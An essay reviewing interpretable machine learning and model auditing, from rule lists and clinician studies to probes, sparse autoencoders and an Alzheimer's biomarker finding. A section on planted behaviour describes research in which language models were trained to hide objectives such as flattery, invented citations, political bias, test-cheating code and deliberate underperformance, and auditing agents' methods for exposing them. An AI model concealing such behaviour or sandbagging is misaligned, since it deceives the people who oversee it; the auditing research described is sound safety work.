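Many researchers believe that readable models predict less well. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) accepts that making a model easier to understand sometimes lowers its accuracy. Rudin argues that the difference is usually small for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or debt, and says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In a 2018 credit-risk competition run by the company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes predicted no better.

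Rudin has a theory about why this happens. A limited set of data usually can't show which of many good models is best. If two models disagree about 10% of 7,000 people, for example, their error rates have to differ by about 0.7 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, so she concludes that a developer can choose a readable one with little loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues treated the existence of many equally good models as a danger, because models with equal scores can behave differently on other data.

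According to the theory, a good simple model is likely to exist, but this is not guaranteed. As the data grow, fewer models remain about equally accurate, so the theory should apply best to small or noisy data sets. Finding a good simple model also reveals nothing about the black box a bank already uses, which may be equally accurate but reject different people.

Recent evidence on tables of data mostly supports Rudin's view, although much of it comes from people who design readable models. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that additive models often match the accuracy of the most complex ones. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested a new method on twelve clinical data sets. The method builds small trees, uses each original variable in at most one of them, and adds up their results. Krishnamoorthy describes its accuracy as competitive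 with XGBoost and other methods that combine many trees, and its models had 9 to 87 times fewer conditions to read than XGBoost's.

In the same study, a standard additive model of breast cancer data with 30 variables contained more than 12,000 items to inspect, which raises doubt about how readable such models are. The count overstates the difficulty because it treats each small step of a curve as a separate item, whereas a person would look at the whole curve. But that person would still have to go through 30 curves and any terms for pairs of variables, which is much more work than reading a list of three rules.

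Economists have a way to measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains it as the model's completeness:

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

The baseline is a naive guess, and a flexible black box can approximate the best achievable error. If guessing is wrong 40% of the time, a black box 20% and a rule list 22%, the rule list achieves 18 of the possible 20 percentage points of improvement, so it is 90% complete. Liang cites several studies in which economic models with a few parameters were nearly complete, for example in predicting how people value lotteries or how often they cooperate in a repeated game. These are laboratory problems with few inputs. Liang also reports that machine learning predicts some outcomes better than classic economic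 models do, including a person's future jobs and wages.

Images are harder, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a person. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with examples learned in training. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head and throat to those of sparrows in the training photographs and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The matches are part of the network's calculation, unlike a saliency map. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person who can see which patches it matched may still not know what they have in common. Experts already know how to describe birds' markings, but for an X-ray that reveals race, the network might match two patches of lung that look ordinary to a radiologist.

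Companies have little financial reason to look for readable models, since it is hard to charge for each use of a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests a law against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require any company that sells a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, because auditors would get the figures they need to calculate completeness, and regulators would not have to decide which models count as readable.

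### Rules that mislead their readers

Even a short set of rules can mislead. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked the rules produced by widely used software for two defects. One is overlap, where rules that lead to different decisions apply to the same case. Suppose a bank has the rules "accept anyone who earns over £40,000" and "reject anyone with four missed payments". Both apply to an applicant who earns £50,000 and has missed four payments, so the decision depends on how the software settles conflicts. Someone who read only the first rule could wrongly conclude that the income was enough.

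In rule sets from a program called Orange, on average about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, compared with 99% in those from Boomer. Boomer's figure is unsurprising because, as Siala and colleagues acknowledge, the program deliberately combines the votes of many rules to improve accuracy. They counted two rules as overlapping if any possible input fitted both, so some overlaps may contain few real people. A rule list like Rudin's avoids conflicts by stopping at the first match, but each line then applies only to people whom the earlier lines missed, which is easy to follow with three lines but much harder with fifty.

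Each person follows a single path through a decision tree, so the paths don't overlap, but they can contain redundant conditions. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by postcode, then rejects everyone who earns under £20,000, wherever they live. One path would be "postcode in the north, income under £20,000, reject". A reader might suspect discrimination by postcode, although the applicant would have been rejected at any address. Siala and colleagues found redundant conditions in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular free program. In the affected trees, about a third of the conditions were unnecessary, meaning that removing any one of them would not have changed a prediction. For software that searches for the best possible tree, the figure was about 10% in the affected trees. An auditor can run the same checks automatically before anyone reads the rules.

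### People who can see the model

People may also read a model correctly and still miss its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They had 3,800 people recruited online estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

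Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

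| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Model's prediction shown first | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

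In the first two experiments, seeing the weights did not keep people significantly closer to the model's price for an actual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The harm appeared most clearly when the model's mistake was extreme. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the odd layout removed the difference, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, flagging unusual cases automatically and having people make their own estimate first.

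The participants were lay people using one simple formula on one task. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a readable model protects the people it is used on. It also contains some evidence in Rudin's favour. The researchers could design the overpriced apartment because they had read the weights and seen how much the model would add for a third bathroom. Readable weights may therefore help someone checking a model for faults before its release, even if they don't help someone using it to price apartments.

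### Clinicians and flawed advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice from AI models. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the advice came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on.

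Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, though even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the planted flaws. A model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have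 it.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations added to a black box, so their result supports Rudin's distrust of such explanations but doesn't show whether clinicians would catch errors in a readable model. In a scoring system, the flaw would be visible in a line such as "aged 80 or over: 3 points for pneumonia". Doctors might object to it immediately, or they might miss it as people missed the third bathroom.

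Other medical experiments have also found that explanations add little to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map added. They were right 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% of the time, and the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, or 15.7%, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed altered images over two kinds of attribution, and reported more understanding and trust, though more trust is an advantage only if the model is right.

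In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants decided whether patients had strep throat. With advice from an AI model, they caught 60% to 62% of the true cases, whether the advice came with the model's accuracy figures, the contribution of each symptom or examples of similar patients. Stating the model's accuracy did about as well as explaining its prediction. With a clinical prediction rule, the kind of readable aid that doctors have long used, participants caught only 10%. A hospital therefore can't assume a rule works well because staff understand it. The comparison doesn't show that readable rules are worse in general, though, since a different cut-off might have let the rule catch more cases but also raise more false alarms.

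Small samples are a problem in this research. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) divided 101 physicians into four groups of 23 to 30 to compare formats of explanation. With groups that small, a study can detect only large differences. Experiments like the one with 457 clinicians are expensive, so a hospital testing its own staff and model may have to run a smaller one.

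A hospital could test whether its doctors catch a model's errors by planting some. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) provides a design for this. The researchers took a model that recommends insulin doses and shuffled the reasons attached to its advice in ten cases. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons happened to make medical sense, and the doctors who then chose the doses did not know that anything was wrong. A hospital could plant wrong doses as well as wrong reasons, and count how many its doctors catch before using the model on patients.

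## Evidence from a model's internal workings

Most of the models that hospitals, lenders and employers use can't be read like a short list of rules. An auditor with white-box access can still examine their weights and activations (the numbers that each layer produces). Researchers and auditors disagree about whether an audit needs to include this examination.

### Harm or reasons

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss flaws in how it reaches its answers. A model with biased reasoning may pass if the auditor doesn't guess the right inputs to try. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them and leave the flaw in place. If the audit finds a problem, the developer's main remedy is to train the model on the cases it got wrong, which may not remove the cause.

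Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms without looking inside them, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She says she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she sees no need to know its reasoning. She thinks even the programmers don't really understand their algorithms. In her view, engineers should find the cause of a problem, and auditors who also sold repairs would have a reason to look for problems they could repair.

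The hospital model that predicted spending is good evidence for O'Neil's view. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the harm using records alone, while someone who studied the model's weights might have found only a sound method of predicting costs.

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk supports the argument of Casper and colleagues. Records of past patients would have shown accurate predictions and no harm, because the danger came from using the model to decide admissions. Historical data can't show that a system will *consistently* pass O'Neil's tests if its use or its population changes. Knowing which pattern the model relies on helps auditors judge whether it will.

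The two sides also have different systems in mind. O'Neil audits systems that have already made decisions about many people, while many of Casper and colleagues' examples are language models, which accept any text and may have no past decisions to examine when they are audited. Developers worry that auditors could leak a model's weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or in a secure room at the company. These arrangements are worth the trouble only if looking inside a model produces reliable evidence.

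### Reading information with a probe

The simplest internal test is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property from a model's internal activity. To build one for race, an auditor runs the model on X-rays from patients whose race is known and saves the activations from one layer. The auditor then fits a classifier to these activations, usually a weighted sum:

probability = σ(w·x + b).

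Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The audited model stays the same throughout. The auditor then measures the probe's AUROC on patients the probe was not trained on.

Casper and colleagues think probes can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to conservative and liberal users. Querying the chatbot can reveal examples, but finding none proves little. If no probe could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have a stronger reason to think that the answers don't depend on the user's politics.

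A successful probe is harder to interpret. Glocker, Jones and colleagues demonstrated this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network to detect diseases in X-rays from Stanford, froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. They did the same with three other networks. The table gives the AUROC for recognising each racial group.

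| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had not been trained on any X-rays, so it can't have learned to detect race in them. Its features were still as useful for predicting race as the disease model's. An auditor who tested only the disease model would probably have concluded that it had learned to recognise race. The same caution applies to the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, in which a classifier predicted race from a diagnostic model's internal activity.

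Even if a disease model encodes race, its diagnoses may not depend on race. Suppose the last layer receives two features, x₁ and x₂, and scores disease as x₁ + x₂, while a probe can predict race perfectly from x₁ − x₂. If the difference varies independently of the sum, the disease score contains no information about race.

A failed probe just before the last layer would be more informative. The disease score is a weighted sum of the features there, so if no weighted sum predicts race, the disease score doesn't either. A failed probe in an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers can combine activations in ways that a simple probe can't. With X-rays, though, an auditor will seldom see a probe fail, since even a network with random weights preserves enough of the image to predict race.

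### Testing whether a model uses the information

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease model used race, starting with its errors. The model wrongly reported no disease in 23% of Black patients who had disease, compared with 20% of White patients who did. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and in how common disease was, both figures were 20%. But for fluid around the lungs, the model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients, and the gap was still six percentage points after matching, at 72% and 78%.

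Next, the researchers trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC for disease was within about 0.01 of the original disease model's, so learning to predict race did not help it detect disease. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a model that already used race would gain nothing from being trained to predict it. The combined network's race predictions are better evidence. They were much more accurate than those from probes of the original model, by about 0.17 on average, so the original model encoded race less strongly than it could have.

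Glocker and colleagues also compared the directions in which the activations varied. In the disease model, the direction with the most variation separated patients with fluid around the lungs from patients with no finding. Black and White patients had similar positions along it, as did men and women. But the final scores for fluid still differed significantly between Black and White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, and they caution that their methods could miss a weak link.

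All of this evidence is correlational. An auditor can test directly whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and seeing whether the output changes. When Karvonen and Marks moved the internal representation of every applicant to the midpoint between two racial groups, the hiring gaps shrank. An auditor of an X-ray model could similarly remove the direction that a race probe had found and measure the effect on the scores for fluid. Removing other directions of similar size would show how much of that effect came from disturbing the model in any way.

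### From activations to features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a general version of this test. Their example is a language model choosing between "is" and "are". They run it on "The teacher" and "The teachers" and save the value of one internal component from the plural sentence. Then they run the singular sentence again with the saved value in place of the component's own. The component's effect is

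m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x).

Here x is the singular sentence, a is the component's value and a′ is the saved value from the plural sentence. The metric m measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". If replacing a with a′ raises m, the model uses that component to tell singular from plural. When there is no second sentence to compare, the researchers set the component to zero instead.

An auditor also needs components that people can interpret. Single neurons seldom qualify, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which people then try to name. It represents each activation as

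x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input. b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps ε small but also penalises large values of f, so most values of f are zero for any given input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many possible features as numbers in x.

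A person has to decide what each of the autoencoder's features represents by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and the words that become more or less likely when it is removed. The remainder ε made up between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can use this method to inspect what the model does with that part.

Testing every feature by rerunning the model would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with a version of integrated gradients, which is also used to attribute predictions to inputs. They then removed features to see what actually changed.

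### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Researchers used these methods to repair a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that decides from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every answer there right from gender alone.

The researchers found 67 features that had a large effect on the classifier's answers and judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession, including one that promoted words associated with women. They set these 55 features to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

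| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using labelled balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using labelled balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
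| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most ways of removing a shortcut from a classifier need labelled cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A hospital may have none, for instance if all its X-rays of one disease came from a single machine. In one test without such cases, people read the internal features of a classifier that used gender to tell nurses from professors. They removed almost all of its dependence on gender, bringing its predictions close to the roughly 50% match with gender expected of a classifier that ignored it. They did as well overall as a method that used labelled examples of male nurses and female professors. After retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one that had learned from balanced data.

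*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders trained for a specialised subject and reports that they removed gender more effectively than general ones. But it used labelled balanced data to choose the features, so it supports the claim that removing features works, but not that people can choose them unaided.

Marks and colleagues say that their method doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. Their experiment only partly tests this, because they had created the shortcut and knew what it was when they judged the features. Gender is also easy to recognise in a biography, and anyone can see that it shouldn't determine whether a model classifies someone as a nurse. A radiologist judging an unfamiliar feature of an X-ray model might be as unsure as a doctor reading an odd curve in an additive model.

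### Comparing autoencoders with simple probes

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, so an auditor would want to know whether they do better than simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page newspaper headlines. For each task, the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder features that differed most between the yes and no examples, then compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

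They then tested whether practitioners would benefit from having the autoencoder as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. The autoencoder did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test AUROC. It also didn't meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong.

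Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the kind of text changed. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The label "mentions of living rooms" would have been accurate for the English test but misleading about how the feature would behave on other text.

The labels given to features can be wrong. A language model labelled one feature "names of researchers and scientific authors", although the feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99. An auditor who searched the labels for signs of discrimination by nationality would have missed this feature.

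Autoencoders helped to find a shortcut in one dataset. On a task that required telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that they could have discovered this without the autoencoder, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million pieces of other text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

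Weak comparisons may explain some of the earlier enthusiasm. Autoencoder probes that used only the last word or symbol of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could too.

These results are consistent with the experiment with professors and nurses. A probe needs labels for the property it reads. Kantamneni and colleagues always had them, whereas Marks and colleagues used features to look for a shortcut without labelled examples of it. Once an auditor suspects gender, a simple probe may be enough. Autoencoders are more promising when the auditor doesn't know which property to look for, although the punctuation example shows that a simple probe can sometimes reveal an unsuspected property too.

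### Checking an internal explanation

An internal explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third study concluded that both were partly right but used methods too different for their results to be compared. Lan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that several mechanisms can match a behaviour equally well.

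They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments, and gradually agree on guidelines for checking such claims. Some of their suggested checks apply directly to the methods above.

| Evidence | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads race | The model may not use race | Change the information and measure the output |
| Replacing a component changes the output | The result may depend on which replacement the researcher chose | Repeat with several kinds of input |
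| A feature matches a concept | The feature may be silent in some cases of that concept | Measure the share of cases it catches |
| Any method gives a plausible result | It might do so for a model that has learned nothing | Run it on a random network |

They add that each component in an explanation with several components should be necessary. If the explanation fits the model equally well without a component, that component doesn't belong in it.

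Experiments with random networks by Glocker and colleagues, and by Adebayo and colleagues for saliency maps, show how valuable such checks can be. Lan and colleagues argue for their guidelines but don't test whether the guidelines would catch more errors than ordinary peer review. They warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour. Still, a regulator who is told that a model doesn't use race could reasonably ask for the results of these checks before accepting the claim.

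### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods more directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams with different levels of access examine it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 trial, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Both results support examining models' internal workings, but the four teams in the first trial are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill.

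Human auditors are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some copies invented citations or flattered users, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

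The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 40,000 documents that described it and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method, which gave 56 models in total. The agent examined each model 16 times with each tool and finished by making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

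The agent could always chat with the model. The extra black-box tools worked as follows:

- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the user's next message.
- **Prefilling:** the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model finishes it.

In the assisted versions, another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. The agent could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. One white-box tool, honesty steering, shifted the activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

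| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

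The other white-box tools all did much worse than the three assisted ones. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, as did the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into predicted words. Two tools did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in plain English, and the other steered the model towards confessing.

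The effect of the five white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents, but success stayed at about 34% among those that had learned from conversations. With the more effective training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

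The best black-box tool, assisted text completion, was just as uneven. It succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since its overall rate was 58%, it must have averaged about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. Much of this tool's success therefore depends on how the researchers planted the flaws.

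White-box tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about specific policies and succeeded in 8 attempts, but with assisted prefilling it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped there. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote user messages in which people said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the bias in most attempts.

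Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. In other cases, steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent or an experienced person might make better use of the same internal evidence, so the low scores don't prove that the evidence is missing.

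These results give O'Neil's view only limited support. The agent succeeded by questioning models, while her audits rely on records of how a system treated people, and no such records existed for the planted behaviours.

### From planted flaws to credit and medical models

A hospital or bank can't apply these success rates to its X-ray or credit models. The black-box tools worked by getting a language model to produce revealing text, for example by having it finish a sentence or write a user's next message. An X-ray model returns a probability and a credit model returns a score, so the auditor has to go back to altering inputs and examining records. AuditBench did not test those black-box methods.

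The planted behaviours were also easy to put into words. The researchers wrote a description of each one and used another language model to check whether the agent's guess matched it. Nobody can yet describe the pattern that reveals race in an X-ray, so an agent could find the activations involved and still be unable to say what the pattern is.

Internal tools may have had an unrealistic advantage too. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that people can interpret. A shortcut that a medical model learns along with the signs of a disease may be spread more widely through its activations and be harder to isolate. But the researchers had trained the language models to conceal their behaviour. A bank's model is not normally trained to do this, so in that respect it should be easier to audit.

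The scoring does not count false alarms. All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. A lender accused of using a proxy for race would want to know how often the same method wrongly flags a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues did compare flawed models with sound ones, using hospital tags planted in X-rays, but they tested explanations rather than different levels of access.

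A more relevant trial would combine the two designs. Researchers could train several credit or X-ray models and plant shortcuts in the training data for only some of them. One group of auditors would be limited to querying the models and seeing past decisions, while another would also receive the weights. Comparing the flaws each group found, and the sound models it wrongly flagged, would directly measure what internal access adds.

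## Machine-found patterns turned into claims people can test

Looking inside a model can also give researchers an idea that they can test without the model. Suppose the internal activity of a credit model suggests that it relies on how often applicants move house. Anyone with repayment records can check whether people who move often default more. The work usually has five steps:

1. Find what drives the model's predictions.
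2. Describe it in terms that people can apply without the model.
3. Measure the described pattern directly and build a simple model from it.
4. Test the simple model on people whose data played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Look for the mechanism, by experiment if possible.

Many projects stop before turning a pattern into a claim people can test. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, whose network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The knees presumably had physical defects that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the study could not isolate them, so other researchers had nothing to measure.

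Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, argue that the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter as long as it was produced without the data used to test it. An expert's hunch and a language model's suggestion can face the same test. Misreading a model is therefore less dangerous to science, because a claim based on the misreading will often fail on fresh data. An auditor also needs to know whether the lender's model uses the pattern. Even if frequent movers do default more often, the model may be using a different pattern.

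### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A second network used Pleiades' output for a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person had Alzheimer's disease. It used only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. This second network was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had a diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

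*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining AI models, looked for the pattern behind the predictions. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length accurately from Pleiades' last layer. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

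Fragment length has a known connection to biology. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and the stretch around one spool is about 147 base pairs long, or 167 with the piece that links it to the next. Fragments shorter than 147 may come from cells in which this packing has gone wrong. Laboratories can measure length without AI, so Goodfire could turn the finding into a simple model. It calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept 11 of the resulting 2,478 candidates for a logistic regression.

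Goodfire then tested this model on 25 people from another group, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how they had been diagnosed. It compared fragment length with two kinds of measure from earlier research, methylation and the cell types the DNA came from.

| Measures in the simple model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
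| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from slightly better than guessing to excellent because each of the 25 people has a large effect on the result. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, for example, moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. Halving the width of the interval would take about 100 people.

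Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the older measures. The data point that way, but the intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Since the same 25 people took part in every test, an interval for the difference between two models would be most useful, and it can be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

The choice of 11 measures from 2,478 is another reason for caution. Even if none of the candidates were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of its training group and kept only the measures that its selection method picked in at least 90. This removes unstable measures, but every resample comes from the same 81 people, so a strong coincidence among them would appear in most of the resamples too. The second group provides protection against such coincidences, but that protection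 is limited because the group has only 25 people.

Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how the data were collected and not the disease. A larger group would not necessarily fix this. If clinics stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and the DNA broke down in storage, short fragments would identify the patients in that study and in any other with the same storage practice. Goodfire also ran its final classifier on Parkinson's data and got an AUROC of 0.51, which it takes as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That result is evidence against a general sign of brain disease, but it does little to rule out a storage effect, because the Parkinson's samples may have been handled differently.

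A laboratory could address this by having staff handle blood from patients and volunteers in the same way, without knowing which is which, and then measuring the fragments. Finding the mechanism would require further experiments. Some of the selected regions are near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's, but Goodfire says it has not yet confirmed that these regions control those genes.

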